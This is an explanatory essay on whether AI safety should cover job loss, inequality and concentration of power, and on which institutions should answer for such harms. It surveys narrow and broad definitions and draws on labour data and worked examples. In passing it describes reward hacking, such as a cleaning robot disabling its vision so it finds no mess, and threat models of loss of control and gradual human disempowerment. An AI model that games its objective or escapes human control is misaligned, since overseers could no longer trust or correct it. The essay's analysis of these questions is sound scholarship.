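# Whether AI safety should cover job loss and inequality, and which institutions answer for which AI harms

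## The harms, the field and the institutions

AI safety is the field that works to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People disagree about which harms it should cover. Some use the term only for catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of mass deaths, very large damage or a lasting loss of human control. Others would also include job loss, inequality and concentration of power. People also disagree about whether each harm should be the responsibility of bodies that governments create specifically for AI, or of the labour ministries, tax authorities and competition regulators that existed long before it.

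A firm might deploy a model to do sales and design work, then cut a thousand jobs. Has anything unsafe happened if the model did exactly what its developers and the firm wanted, and nobody used it to attack anyone?

Real firms have come close to this. Livspace, a home-interiors company in Bengaluru, laid off around 1,000 people, about 12 per cent of its staff, as it put AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) into sales, operations, design and marketing, according to The Hans India's *Livspace Cuts 1,000 Jobs as It Pivots to an AI-Driven Future* (2026). Republic World's *Cloudflare Joins Amazon, Oracle in AI-Led Tech Layoffs* reported that Cloudflare, an internet security company, announced more than 1,100 job cuts alongside a 34 per cent rise in revenue. It is uncertain whether AI took over the work in such cases. In CBS News' *More companies are pointing to AI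 as they lay off employees*, Lisa Simon, chief economist at the labour-data firm Revelio Labs, calls AI "a little bit of a front and an excuse" for now. At the imagined firm, however, the model did replace the workers.

People who study AI risk have tended to sort harms into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where someone uses it to do harm. The thousand jobs fit neither category. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this sorting leaves out harms that arise because a technology changes people's incentives. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as designed, but interlocking timetables meant that states had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one contested reading this helped to bring about the war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such risks structural and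 count labour displacement among them, since AI may make it more attractive to replace labour with capital.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also offer a rough test, which is whether one person could greatly reduce the chance of harm by acting differently. That is possible with an accident or misuse, but it would make little difference to a structural risk. If the imagined firm had kept its thousand staff while its competitors bought the model, it might have lost the business and the jobs anyway. So they give good grounds for saying that AI can do harm while working properly, but they do not settle whether such AI should be called "unsafe".

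### Three harms that can come apart

Labour displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or wages by people whose tasks AI takes over. It can happen without dismissals. Daniel Keum, a management scholar at Columbia Business School, says in CBS News' *AI job cuts are rising* (2026) that it has so far come mainly through reduced hiring, especially of junior workers. Inequality is the gap between people or groups in income, wealth or opportunity. Concentration of power is the gathering of economic, political or military control in few hands, and each kind of control calls for different remedies.

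Displacement need not increase inequality. If the thousand workers earned well above the average and moved to average jobs, the gap in wages might narrow. The state could also tax the gains from automation and compensate the people who lost by it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, mention such proposals and note that some groups have lived without needing to work, from ancient aristocrats to many citizens of Qatar today. They add that unemployment has deep links with unhappiness, self-doubt and isolation, so a transfer that fully replaced a worker's income would still leave part of the harm.

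Inequality can also rise while everyone keeps their job, if the extra output goes to shareholders or to a few very highly paid people. Russell and his co-authors raise the possibility that automation pushes incomes further towards a power law, a distribution in which a small number of people at the top receive a very large share.

Power can also become concentrated without layoffs. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) describes the Chinese Communist Party's AI surveillance systems in Xinjiang, which can track almost every aspect of people's lives. Such surveillance tightens political control even if no one's wages change. If AI favours large companies through increasing returns to scale, one supplier may also come to dominate a market while its own workforce grows. Conversely, if the thousand jobs disappeared from fifty small, fiercely competing firms, workers would be displaced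 without any obvious concentration of power.

### Three questions that people run together

Asking whether AI safety should cover job loss raises at least three questions: what a research field should study, which problems an institution should be required to deal with (its remit), and who is responsible for repairing a harm once it has happened.

How AI safety is defined has practical consequences. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *What Is AI Safety?* that the boundary of a discipline affects what its members read, whom they work with and which research trends they take seriously. It also affects whom politicians treat as experts. If job displacement lies outside AI safety, a government that consults AI safety experts may hear nothing about it.

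Still, including a subject in the field does not make any particular institution responsible for it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark included economics and law in their research programme, but left open whether existing internet law should handle legal questions about AI or those questions needed separate treatment. They cite a proposal by the legal scholar Ryan Calo for a new Federal Robotics Commission in the United States.

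That commission would have been a specialist institution, meaning one set up to deal with AI. A real example is the US AI Safety Institute, which described its purpose as advancing "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI". A general institution deals with one kind of problem whatever its cause. The US Department of Labor, for example, oversees unemployment insurance, which workers claim in the same way whether their employer lost a contract, moved abroad or bought an AI model.

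Who should repair the harm is also a separate question. Andrew Tran, a product designer whom Meta laid off in 2026, told CBS News that companies in general should have an obligation to retrain their workforces. One of the Semafor journalists looked instead to the state, listing universal healthcare, better unemployment benefits, childcare and affordable housing. Neither answer implies anything about what AI safety researchers should work on.

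What AI safety researchers should study, what the national AI institute should cover, and who should pay for the harms are separate questions, and a person can consistently include job loss in one answer and leave it out of another. Someone might want AI safety researchers to study displacement because those researchers know what the models can do, want the institute to keep to dangerous capabilities because its staff is small, and want general taxation to pay for retraining. Someone else might confine the research field to catastrophes and still hold that the firm owes its thousand former employees compensation. In much of the argument over scope, people rebut an answer to one of these questions with an answer to another.

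### How the camps formed

Economic questions were part of the field early on. In 2015, Russell and colleagues published a set of research priorities in *AI Magazine*, drafted with input from a conference that year. More than 8,000 people signed the accompanying open letter. The short-term half of the priorities begins with AI's economic impact. Russell and colleagues ask when and in what order automation will reach various jobs, how it will affect the wages of less skilled workers, and what the pros and cons are of educational reform, apprenticeships, minimum-wage law, tax changes and the safety net. They also ask whether GDP per head would still be a usable measure in a heavily automated economy.

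"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" is weaker evidence for a broad definition of AI safety than it may look. Its stated subject is "robust and beneficial" AI, so it shows that economics and control of AI once shared a research agenda, but not that anyone then classed job loss as a safety problem. The paper treats job loss as a near-term topic and superintelligence as a distant one, and its long-term half covers verification, validity, security and control but has no economics section.

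People were already arguing over that division. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with long-term risks from AI, watched all four White House symposia on AI in 2016. In *Transcript*, Conn (2016) recalled that researchers often insisted that talks should deal only with short-term issues.

The same year brought the paper that gave AI safety much of its technical agenda. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". Their running example is an office cleaning robot, and each of their five problems is a way for it to go wrong:

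- it knocks over a vase because its objective mentions only cleaning (negative side effects)
- it switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking)
- it cannot ask a human about every object that it might throw away (scalable oversight)
- it tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration)
- it carries habits learned in an office onto a factory floor (distributional shift)

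The imagined firm's model does none of these things. It met its objective and the result surprised nobody, so by this definition there was no accident. Amodei and colleagues do remark, in discussing side effects, that what people really care about is avoiding negative externalities, which are harms that fall on others, and a thousand lost livelihoods could count as that. But they had in mind vases and other agents in a robot's surroundings, and they did not apply the idea to labour markets.

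"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" includes economics in a list near the end, under the heading "Related Problems in Safety", beside privacy, fairness, security, abuse and transparency. The economic question is how to predict and respond to the economic and social consequences of machine learning. The paper calls research on all these topics urgent and promising. It narrowed the field by giving most of its space to other problems, but it did not argue that the listed topics fell outside AI safety.

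Later papers set firmer limits on what AI safety covers. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes the field as concerned with the distant dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with human-like breadth. Its next sentence cites *Concrete Problems* as the landmark paper, which is odd because Amodei and colleagues had stressed there that one need not invoke extreme scenarios to discuss accidents. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) describe separate research communities, each defined by a different danger. They assign extinction to AI safety, accidents to robotics, and inequity to fair machine learning, which grew out of worries about biased data and investigations such as the news organisation ProPublica's study of software used in pretrial detention. They do not name mass unemployment as the defining danger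 of any community.

The division became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) recounts that other researchers working on AI harms objected that the letter put speculative risks ahead of harms the industry was already causing. Press coverage and social media turned the dispute into a contest between "AI safety" and "AI ethics". *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the two as "often opposing camps" in a fractured field.

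Bristow and colleagues think it is a caricature to describe two camps, one that cares about extinction and sees a technical problem, and another that cares about bias and injustice and sees a social one. Job loss is a good example of why, since the question of whether AI will soon be able to do most economically useful work does not fit neatly into either camp. Semafor listed job loss separately from both "killer robots" and bias in its map of the factions that month.

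Published papers suggest that the two fields ignore each other more than they fight. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to sort 3,555 papers by how far they engaged with the other field. It classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged and only 32 papers as openly confrontational. The researchers' own labels agreed only moderately with the model's at first, and better after they had read the model's explanations and revised some of their judgments. The counts for the small categories therefore deserve some caution, but the finding that most papers were disengaged is probably reliable.

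Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship at twelve conferences and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. But by their keyword measure, about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields, so the fields seem less separate than the co-authorship figure suggests.

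Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that most work on how AI affects labour conditions is on the ethics side. The labour topics they mention include problems for people who have work, such as algorithmic management and the abuse of crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks.

### Four views

There are now four main positions, which do not match the two camps. The narrow view is that AI safety should cover only catastrophic risks. The broad view, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, is that it should cover every harm from AI, including economic and social harms. The disempowerment view is that job loss and concentration of power belong to AI safety when they could lead people to lose control over their society. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) made a related argument earlier, that ethical failures in governing AI become matters of human survival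 once the technology is powerful enough. The general-institutions view is that tax, labour and competition policy should deal with job loss and inequality, whatever their cause. This view is about institutions, so a person can hold it along with any of the other three.

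## The case for limiting AI safety to catastrophes

In March 2024 a committee that advises the White House on AI held a panel on what the term "AI safety" should include. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reported the debate around it. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said "it's better to just be more precise about the concerns that you have", so that anyone worried about deepfakes talks about deepfakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for more than a decade that AI could kill everyone, wanted separate names for preventing that and for getting banks' AI systems to make fair loans, because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently".

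Aguirre's advice is compatible with a broad field, since people can name each problem precisely and still study them all in one field, as they do with diseases in medicine. Yudkowsky's reason goes further and suggests splitting the problems into separate projects. Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that safety work had always been broadly defined. In her view, the UK's new AI Safety Institute was narrowing that definition to technical questions about future systems.

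Aguirre and Yudkowsky gave no examples about jobs, but others who hold the narrow view have addressed them directly. *Isn't the real concern technological unemployment?*, an explainer for newcomers, calls unemployment "a real concern" but not "the kind of life-and-death risk for humanity that we focus on". In April 2026 the AI news site Transformer published *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which urged the field to take up everyday worries. One reader replied on the site that AI had indeed damaged the job market, but "that's not a *safety* problem; it's a governance problem". A commenter on the 2025 post *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This* wrote that other goals, such as not locking in totalitarianism, were "pretty secondary" to stopping AI from killing people.

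The campaign group ControlAI also narrowed its work. According to *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, it began with short campaigns on several subjects, including deepfakes, and turned to extinction risk from superintelligence once it had the money for a long campaign.

People who think AI safety should be limited to catastrophes seldom set out their reasons as premises and conclusions. Written that way, their reasons form five arguments, some much stronger than others.

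### Nobody can repair an extinction

AI safety should cover only extinction and permanent loss of control to AI systems, because a field with limited time should put first the harms that allow no second attempt. After extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake, and people who had permanently lost control would have no means to take it back. After job loss, by contrast, a government can still pay compensation, fund retraining or change the law.

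The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, gives one of the highest estimates of what is at stake. In its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it expects loss of control to smarter-than-human systems to end humanity and destroy "the future's potential value", meaning everything later generations might have done. In *The Problem*, MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. The argument for limiting AI safety to catastrophes also works with far lower figures. Even a 1 per cent chance of extinction means an expected 80 million deaths among the roughly eight billion people now alive.

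Irreversibility is probably the best answer to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's charge that lines between AI harms are arbitrary. But it draws the line in a slightly different place than most holders of the narrow view want. The premise that governments can repair job loss assumes that the people who lost their jobs can still make a government act. *Alignment Is Not All You Need* raises a problem that most proposals for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, do not address. Countries that live off natural resources, and so depend little on their people's productivity, tend to develop poor institutions and high inequality. If AI did all the work everywhere, it is unclear what incentive any government would have to keep up the payments. Mass job loss could then lead to a distribution of power that nobody outside the ruling group could reverse.

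Some people who worry mainly about extinction accept this. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay that defends a single focus, says one of the movement's central aims is to ensure that "humanity is not fully disempowered". In the expert interviews behind *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), some respondents named extreme inequality and gradual human disempowerment as threats. So if AI safety covers only irreversible harms, it excludes the thousand layoffs at the imagined firm but may include the end result of a great many such layoffs.

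The premises also don't establish the conclusion. They support giving extinction priority, but a field can do that and still study wages.

### Rules that someone can test

A rule can bind a developer only if somebody can check whether the developer has broken it. Evaluators can test a model for particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen, but they cannot determine before release how many people its buyers will lay off, because that depends on wages, competitors and interest rates. If "unsafe" covers both dangerous abilities and job losses, no test can establish that a system is safe. The term should therefore cover only hazards that evaluators can test against a threshold.

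The policy writer Anton Leicht makes a political version of this argument in *Seductive Salience*. He thinks regulation of the most advanced models may have to be so precise that a second-best rule would do more harm than good, and that experts should therefore settle it away from public attention. But he doubts that large-scale redistribution in response to job loss could ever pass without strong public pressure. If he is right, the two subjects call for opposite tactics, and treating both as "AI safety" would probably hurt efforts to regulate advanced models.

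Catastrophic risk may be hard to measure. Leicht points out in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that nobody can observe a change in the risk of extinction. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths to decide whether to move from seat-belt laws to car design or speed limits, but AI safety campaigners have no such count. Their thresholds also go out of date quickly. In Leicht's view, a movement that had committed to regulating models by a fixed amount of training computation, such as 10^25 operations, would have an unworkable demand today. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* adds that people dismiss the field's concerns partly because its members cannot agree on what would count as artificial general intelligence.

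Governments already measure unemployment. Proponents of the narrow view can fairly claim that some catastrophic hazards, chiefly biological and cyber misuse, are suited to tests on a model before release, and that labour displacement is not. Loss of control is only partly suited to such tests. A legislature can write a threshold for one hazard into law regardless of what researchers call their field.

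### Who knows about tax

The third argument is that AI safety researchers should leave jobs and inequality to labour economists and tax officials, who have the relevant expertise. To reduce a harm, people need to know what causes it and which remedies work. AI safety researchers know how models behave, but they have no special knowledge of, for example, how a payroll tax affects hiring.

Albergotti similarly argues that no single agency or profession has the capacity to handle every effect of AI. He asks readers to imagine that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects people from physical harm at work, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers, check the safety of every product and cut carbon emissions.

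His comparison supports a weaker conclusion than he draws. It shows that one office should have one job, but offices with different jobs can belong to the same department. OSHA, for example, is part of the US Department of Labor, which also runs programmes for laid-off workers. Different kinds of researcher can likewise belong to the same field.

The premise about skill would also rule out work that the paper accepts. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* counts computing-power regulation, licensing and treaties as politics that the movement cannot avoid, yet training in machine learning does not prepare anyone to draft a treaty. The field took on that work because its members thought the problem required it, and it recruited or trained people who could do it. It could do the same with labour economists, who are absent partly because of where people have drawn the field's boundary. *AI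 Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) already uses economic theory to analyse how AI affects livelihoods, and it criticises the field's present focus for overlooking the subject.

A more modest version of the argument still holds. Machine learning researchers should not design the tax system, though they may be well placed to tell the people who design it which tasks the next models will be able to perform.

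### Where the next researcher does most

The argument from neglectedness is that the next AI safety researcher should work on catastrophes, because far fewer people work on catastrophic risk than on economic harm, and extra effort does more where fewer people are working. A problem is neglected if few people work on it relative to its size. The first people on a problem usually take the most promising tasks, so each newcomer tends to add less than the one before. The argument concerns marginal value, the good one more person would do given everyone already at work, and does not depend on catastrophes being the bigger problem.

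Suppose, for example, that AI-driven job loss will do 1,000 units of harm and 10,000 people work on it. A catastrophe has an expected harm of 200 units (its harm multiplied by its probability), and 100 people work on it. Suppose also that each doubling of the number of people working on a problem removes 1 per cent of its harm.

- For job loss, a doubling removes 10 units and takes another 10,000 people, which averages 0.001 units each.
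- For the catastrophe, a doubling removes 2 units and takes another 100 people, which averages 0.02 units each.

Job loss is five times the larger problem, yet a newcomer does about 20 times as much good by working on the catastrophe.

One part of the jobs problem is how people would keep any economic power after full automation, which *Alignment Is Not All You Need* finds poorly worked out. If this part accounts for 100 of the 1,000 units and only ten people work on it, doubling their number removes 1 unit, or 0.1 units for each newcomer, which is five times the figure for the catastrophe. So the reasoning that counted against assigning the next researcher to job loss in general favors assigning the one after that to this neglected part of it. Neglectedness can be used to rank particular projects, but it gives no reason to permanently exclude a kind of harm from AI safety.

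The ranking also changes over time. In the example, the advantage of working on the catastrophe disappears once 2,000 people do so. Actual funding for work on existential risk has grown too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, which created a supply of people who went to work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Anyone who uses this argument today needs a current count of the people working on existential risk and of those researching AI-driven displacement. Counting all labour economists would be unfair because most of their work is about other things.

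The advantage also depends on the assumption that a doubling removes the same share of each harm. If doubling the number of catastrophe researchers removed only 0.05 per cent of the harm, the advantage would again disappear. Some people who are very worried about extinction give reasons to expect a low figure. MIRI's 2024 update says that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent extinction. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that the best practices already exist but nobody enforces them. On either account, adding a campaigner might now help more than adding a researcher.

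People who accept MIRI's estimate of the danger hardly need this argument, because they consider catastrophe the largest problem as well as a neglected one.

### Keeping both parties

The last argument for keeping contested social questions out of "AI safety" is political. Binding rules on AI need votes from more than one party. If the term comes to include those questions, one party will treat AI safety as the other's cause and vote against all of it. An attendee at the 2024 panel told Albergotti about a worry that AI safety would become a synonym for what conservatives call "woke AI".

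*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* gives the fullest defence of this limit. It imagines an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2035, and argues that people would start to doubt the warning if the astronomer also posted about zoning reform between television appearances. Its real-world precedent is climate change, which became polarised despite a universal message about protecting the planet. Industries with money at stake worked for decades to make the subject look left-wing, and activists helped them by taking positions on other causes. The essay therefore recommends that safety organisations be formally non-partisan, that their public figures keep unrelated opinions to themselves, and that the movement seek champions on both the left and the right.

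There is some evidence that the danger is real. *Alignment and Safety, Part One*, a 2026 history of the term, reports that the Trump administration and technology interests tied AI safety to "wokeness" in order to dismiss widely held worries. But those worries included both unemployment and extinction, so job loss looks more like one of the concerns being dismissed than the reason AI safety was called "woke".

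The essay's examples of needless politics are housing, immigration, feminism and the Middle East. It does not mention job loss from AI, which is hardly a separate cause from AI safety in the way zoning is. Job loss need not be a left-wing issue, either. Another reader of the Transformer article thought that mass unemployment, with permanent dependence on state payments, would horrify the populist right if someone described it in that movement's own language. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects strategists in both US parties to think the issue could win them a majority. That gives both parties a reason to take it up, but to use it against each other.

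A better reason for caution is that job loss might crowd out other AI safety concerns. In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, Leicht argues that labour questions tend to dominate any issue they become part of, because voters notice unemployment and politicians are used to promising jobs. He sees three options for safety advocates. They can ally with workers whose jobs are at risk, as they did when they sought support from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for SB 1047, a Californian AI bill. This makes it harder to win over officials who favour the technology. They can ally with those officials and suffer in any later backlash. Or they can stay out, and risk that no politician will accept the downsides of their proposals.

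Limiting AI safety to extinction risks can also reduce support for it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) warns that tying the field to existential threats may create resistance to safety measures among people who do not believe the predictions. The case for a narrow scope depends on whether it loses less support than a broad one would, and its defenders mostly assume that it does.

### Giving up the word "safety"

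Some people who wanted a narrow field stopped defending the term "AI safety". *Alignment and Safety, Part One*, whose writer was a founding research director at the UK's AI safety institute, explains how the term's meaning broadened. Around 2015, people worried about extinction adopted it partly because it sounded respectable and covered ordinary problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. This worked well enough that researchers with no interest in extinction began to describe their work as AI safety. Others then promoted "AI existential safety" to restore the narrower meaning.

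"AI notkilleveryoneism" is a blunter attempt to limit the field to catastrophes. According to *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control*, Yudkowsky and others used the term facetiously. By March 2023, a post on MIRI's website (2023) used it alongside "alignment" as a name for the problem. The term's ugliness is part of what makes it useful, since nobody is likely to adopt it for a project on fair lending or retraining.

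The word "safety" also described the technical problem badly. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* argues that people can already build systems that are safe in the sense that they won't destroy the world. The difficulty is building one that is also powerful enough to matter.

People disagree about who is to blame for the confusion. Yudkowsky told Albergotti he suspected that people working on AI bias were broadening every such term to kill efforts to prevent extinction. *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone* puts more of the blame on the community, for defining its terms badly and hiding empirical claims in the definitions. The history of the 2015 tactic fits this explanation better than Yudkowsky's. The paper recommends "AI safety" for reducing any negative impact of AI and "AI existential safety" for preventing existential catastrophes. Following this recommendation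 means accepting the broad definition of "safety" and giving the narrower project another name.

Others adopted the term "AI security". Leicht expects legislators to recognize the change of name, because the head of AI security who testifies will look a lot like the former head of AI safety.

A few critics on the labour side would gladly leave the word "safety" to the people worried about catastrophe. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* warns that activists who accept "safe AI" as their goal may end up auditing systems whose extraction of data and labour they had meant to oppose.

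## The case for including every harm from AI

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini would rather keep the word "safety" and apply it to all the harm that AI does. Under the definition they defend, which they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety "just in case it is aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from the development and deployment of AI systems. Philosophers use "just in case" to mean "if and only if", so only the project's aim counts. A study of how to help the imagined firm's thousand former workers would belong to the field as fully as a study of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

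Many researchers would probably agree with this definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the field often works by a different one. Wikipedia's article on AI safety is a small example. It defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk.

They find two rival definitions in use. The Catastrophic Conception is roughly the narrow view, with the stress on future systems. The Engineering Conception makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that looks for hazards in a machine and its surroundings, estimates how likely each one is and recommends ways to reduce it. Under the Engineering Conception, a project counts only if it uses the engineers' methods. The three definitions sort research differently:

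| | Testing whether hostile inputs make current models fail | Philosophical work on whether AI would seek power | Research on reducing harm from AI layoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety Conception | In | In | In |
| Catastrophic Conception | Only if it bears on future catastrophes | In | Out, unless layoffs could end in catastrophe |
| Engineering Conception | In | Out | Only if it uses engineering methods |

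### What holds the field together

Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose between the definitions by asking which concept of AI safety would be best to have, whatever people now mean by the term. This method, which philosophers call conceptual engineering, requires them to say what the concept is for. They say it should explain why the standard research programmes belong to one field and help to reduce the harm that AI causes.

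The standard programmes vary widely. Some philosophers ask whether any intelligent agent would have reason to gather power, while some machine learning researchers build filters that flag unusual inputs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that these people share the aim of preventing harm. A concern with future catastrophes would not unite them, because most technical work consists of experiments on existing models and is useful against many kinds of harm. *AI Safety for Everyone* supports this with a literature review that found much work on practical problems with current systems. But the review covered mainly peer-reviewed papers. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) report in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* that the people most worried about catastrophe use a website, the Alignment Forum, as a stand-in for a journal. The review therefore probably undercounts their work.

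Different harms can also have the same cause. A language model produces hate speech and instructions for making bombs because its training text contained both, so researchers who study one are likely to learn something about the other.

This works well for hate speech and much less well for job loss. Bad text in the training data did not cause the imagined firm's layoffs, and a researcher who looked inside the model would find nothing wrong with it.

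*Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025) suggests a better link between a range of harms, which is that AI does work cheaply and never refuses it. A criminal can use it to research every victim of a phishing email, and a government can use it to watch everyone. An employer can use it in place of staff, and anyone in power gains subordinates who don't push back against unethical requests. Carlini, a security researcher, wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic. He puts these harms on one spectrum with human extinction, ordered by how capable models would have to be to cause them. In March 2025 he thought mass unemployment would take "quite a bit better models" than those available.

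So job loss shares a cause with harms that everyone counts as AI safety, but it may not share any remedies. Cars, for example, cause both crashes and the decline of town centres, but engineers who work on crash safety can do little to help struggling high streets.

### Whether a broad field would rank by merit

For the second purpose, reducing harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities, one for each definition. The first ranks projects by how much harm of any kind it expects them to prevent. The second does the same but counts only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. Politicians consult each community's experts on the same basis. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the first community would prevent the most harm, because the other two push some good projects down the list before assessing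 them.

If everyone ranks projects perfectly, it follows almost from logic alone that a broad field can't do worse than a narrow one, because it can choose any project open to the narrow one and others besides. But people in a broad field may still rank projects badly. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects, one that would prevent 10 units of catastrophic harm and one that would prevent 4 units of harm to workers. The funder's reviewers can observe wages but not the chance of a catastrophe, so they value the catastrophe project at only 3 and the workers' project, correctly, at 4. A broad field would fund the workers' project and prevent 4 units of harm, while a narrow field that considers only catastrophes would prevent 10. If the catastrophe project really were worth only 3, the broad field would choose correctly and the narrow one would prevent one unit less.

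The case for a broad field therefore depends on which mistakes its funders and reviewers would make, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer no evidence about that. Other sources provide little. According to *Alignment and Safety, Part One*, racial and gender bias were major targets of early safety work on language models. Developers may have judged priorities well, or they may have put first the failures most likely to embarrass them. Albergotti reports that the US AI Safety Institute's mandate included nuclear weapons, privacy and workforce skills, but the mandate doesn't show how the staff divided their time.

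One argument for including every harm is that the Catastrophic Conception, which limits AI safety to catastrophes, encourages gatekeeping. Suppose two teams run similar experiments on a current model, and only one adds that its results will carry over to dangerous future systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, only that team's paper counts as AI safety. Yet the extra claim has nothing to do with the quality of the experiment, and the people most likely to make it already accept the Catastrophic Conception. This is a fair criticism, but mainly of the restriction to future systems. A definition limited to catastrophes could also include those that present models could cause.

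They also warn of "safety-washing", in which a developer talks about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation of what it sells today.

An obvious objection is that work on catastrophes would lose priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. If it prevents more harm than other work, a broad field will still put it first, and if it doesn't, a field limited to catastrophes leaves people less safe. They suspect that it doesn't. This will do little to reassure people who fear extinction, since they are being asked to trust a ranking whose advocates expect it not to put catastrophes first.

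The comparison also counts only the harm that the AI safety community prevents. A heart clinic that turns away people with broken legs treats fewer patients, but the town is no worse off if there is a fracture clinic next door. Anyone who claims that a narrow field leaves more harm in the world has to show that nobody else is dealing with what the field leaves out.

### Power that harms nobody

In their introduction, Harding and Kirk-Giannini list "private concentration of power and resources" among the topics that clearly belong to AI safety. Later, to show that their definition leaves something out, they name questions of power and legitimacy, which "are not naturally posed in the language of harm reduction".

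The two statements are compatible. If one AI supplier came to dominate a market, it could raise prices and hold down wages, and research on preventing those harms would be AI safety. Legitimacy is about who is entitled to decide. Suppose a city has a company's model run its benefits office, and the model pays every claimant correctly and sooner than before. Nobody is poorer, yet residents might object that they never chose the company and can't vote it out. Under the Safety Conception, research on that objection falls outside AI safety.

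If losing a say in government is itself a harm, then getting no explanation of a decision, or no redress for it, is presumably a harm too. Yet Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat research on explanation and redress as largely separate from safety. They also say that safety research takes for granted that an outcome is harmful and that people can measure whether it has happened. Neither assumption is easy to make about losing a say in government.

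The definition is consistent, then, but it covers less than "every harm" suggests. It includes the effects of concentrated power but not the objection many people have to the power itself. It also leaves out most of the question of compensation. The definition's proponents describe accountability as mainly a matter of justice for people whom AI has harmed, so what the firm owes its former employees would be an AI safety question only where the prospect of paying deters firms from doing harm.

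### What AI does to work

Hazra and colleagues make the case for one group of harms in particular. They describe six risks:

- Developers rush out models and leave the costs for later, and the resulting job insecurity makes it harder for people to save in good years for bad ones.
- Firms automate faster than workers can adapt, and highly skilled people and owners of capital take most of the gains.
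- A few AI companies capture the benefits while workers lose bargaining power.
- Poorer countries come to depend on AI that richer countries build.
- Students and researchers who lean on AI learn less, and machine-written text is hard to detect.
- Developers train models on copyrighted work without fair payment, and the models then compete with the people who made it.

Some of their recommendations are ordinary labour policy: better unemployment insurance, a wider safety net and retraining. They also want more competition, more open models, and workers to take part in lobbying so that large AI companies do not write the rules alone. Other recommendations need people who understand how models work. One would require developers to watermark AI-generated content, which means embedding a hidden signal that a machine produced it. A mandate is necessary because a company that adds watermarks voluntarily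 may lose customers to rivals that don't.

The proposal for royalties is similarly technical. Hazra and colleagues point to a scheme that uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that pays each contributor the average of what they add across every possible order of joining. Suppose a model would earn $60 if trained on novelist A's books, $40 if trained on novelist B's, and $80 if trained on both. A adds $60 if she joins first and $40 if she joins second, so she gets $50. B adds $40 or $20, and gets $30. Applying this to real models requires estimating what each work contributed, which is a machine learning problem.

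Their most striking evidence comes from freelance work. After ChatGPT appeared, the weekly number of job posts for writing and for app and web development fell by 21 per cent relative to posts for work that depends more on manual skills. Posts for image creation fell by 17 per cent after image-generating AI appeared. The comparison with manual work helps to rule out a general slump. But the number of posts doesn't show what happened to the freelancers, who might have found other work or taken fewer, larger jobs. Hazra and colleagues also cite a study of freelancers themselves, which found that generative AI had hurt even the best performers.

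The rest of the paper's evidence that AI displaces workers is weaker. The paper cites an estimate that about 80 per cent of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, but "affected" includes people becoming faster at jobs they keep. It also cites a finding that better-paid occupations are more exposed to these models. This finding fits poorly with the paper's claim that automation favours highly skilled workers and displaces the rest, unless exposure mostly helps better-paid workers.

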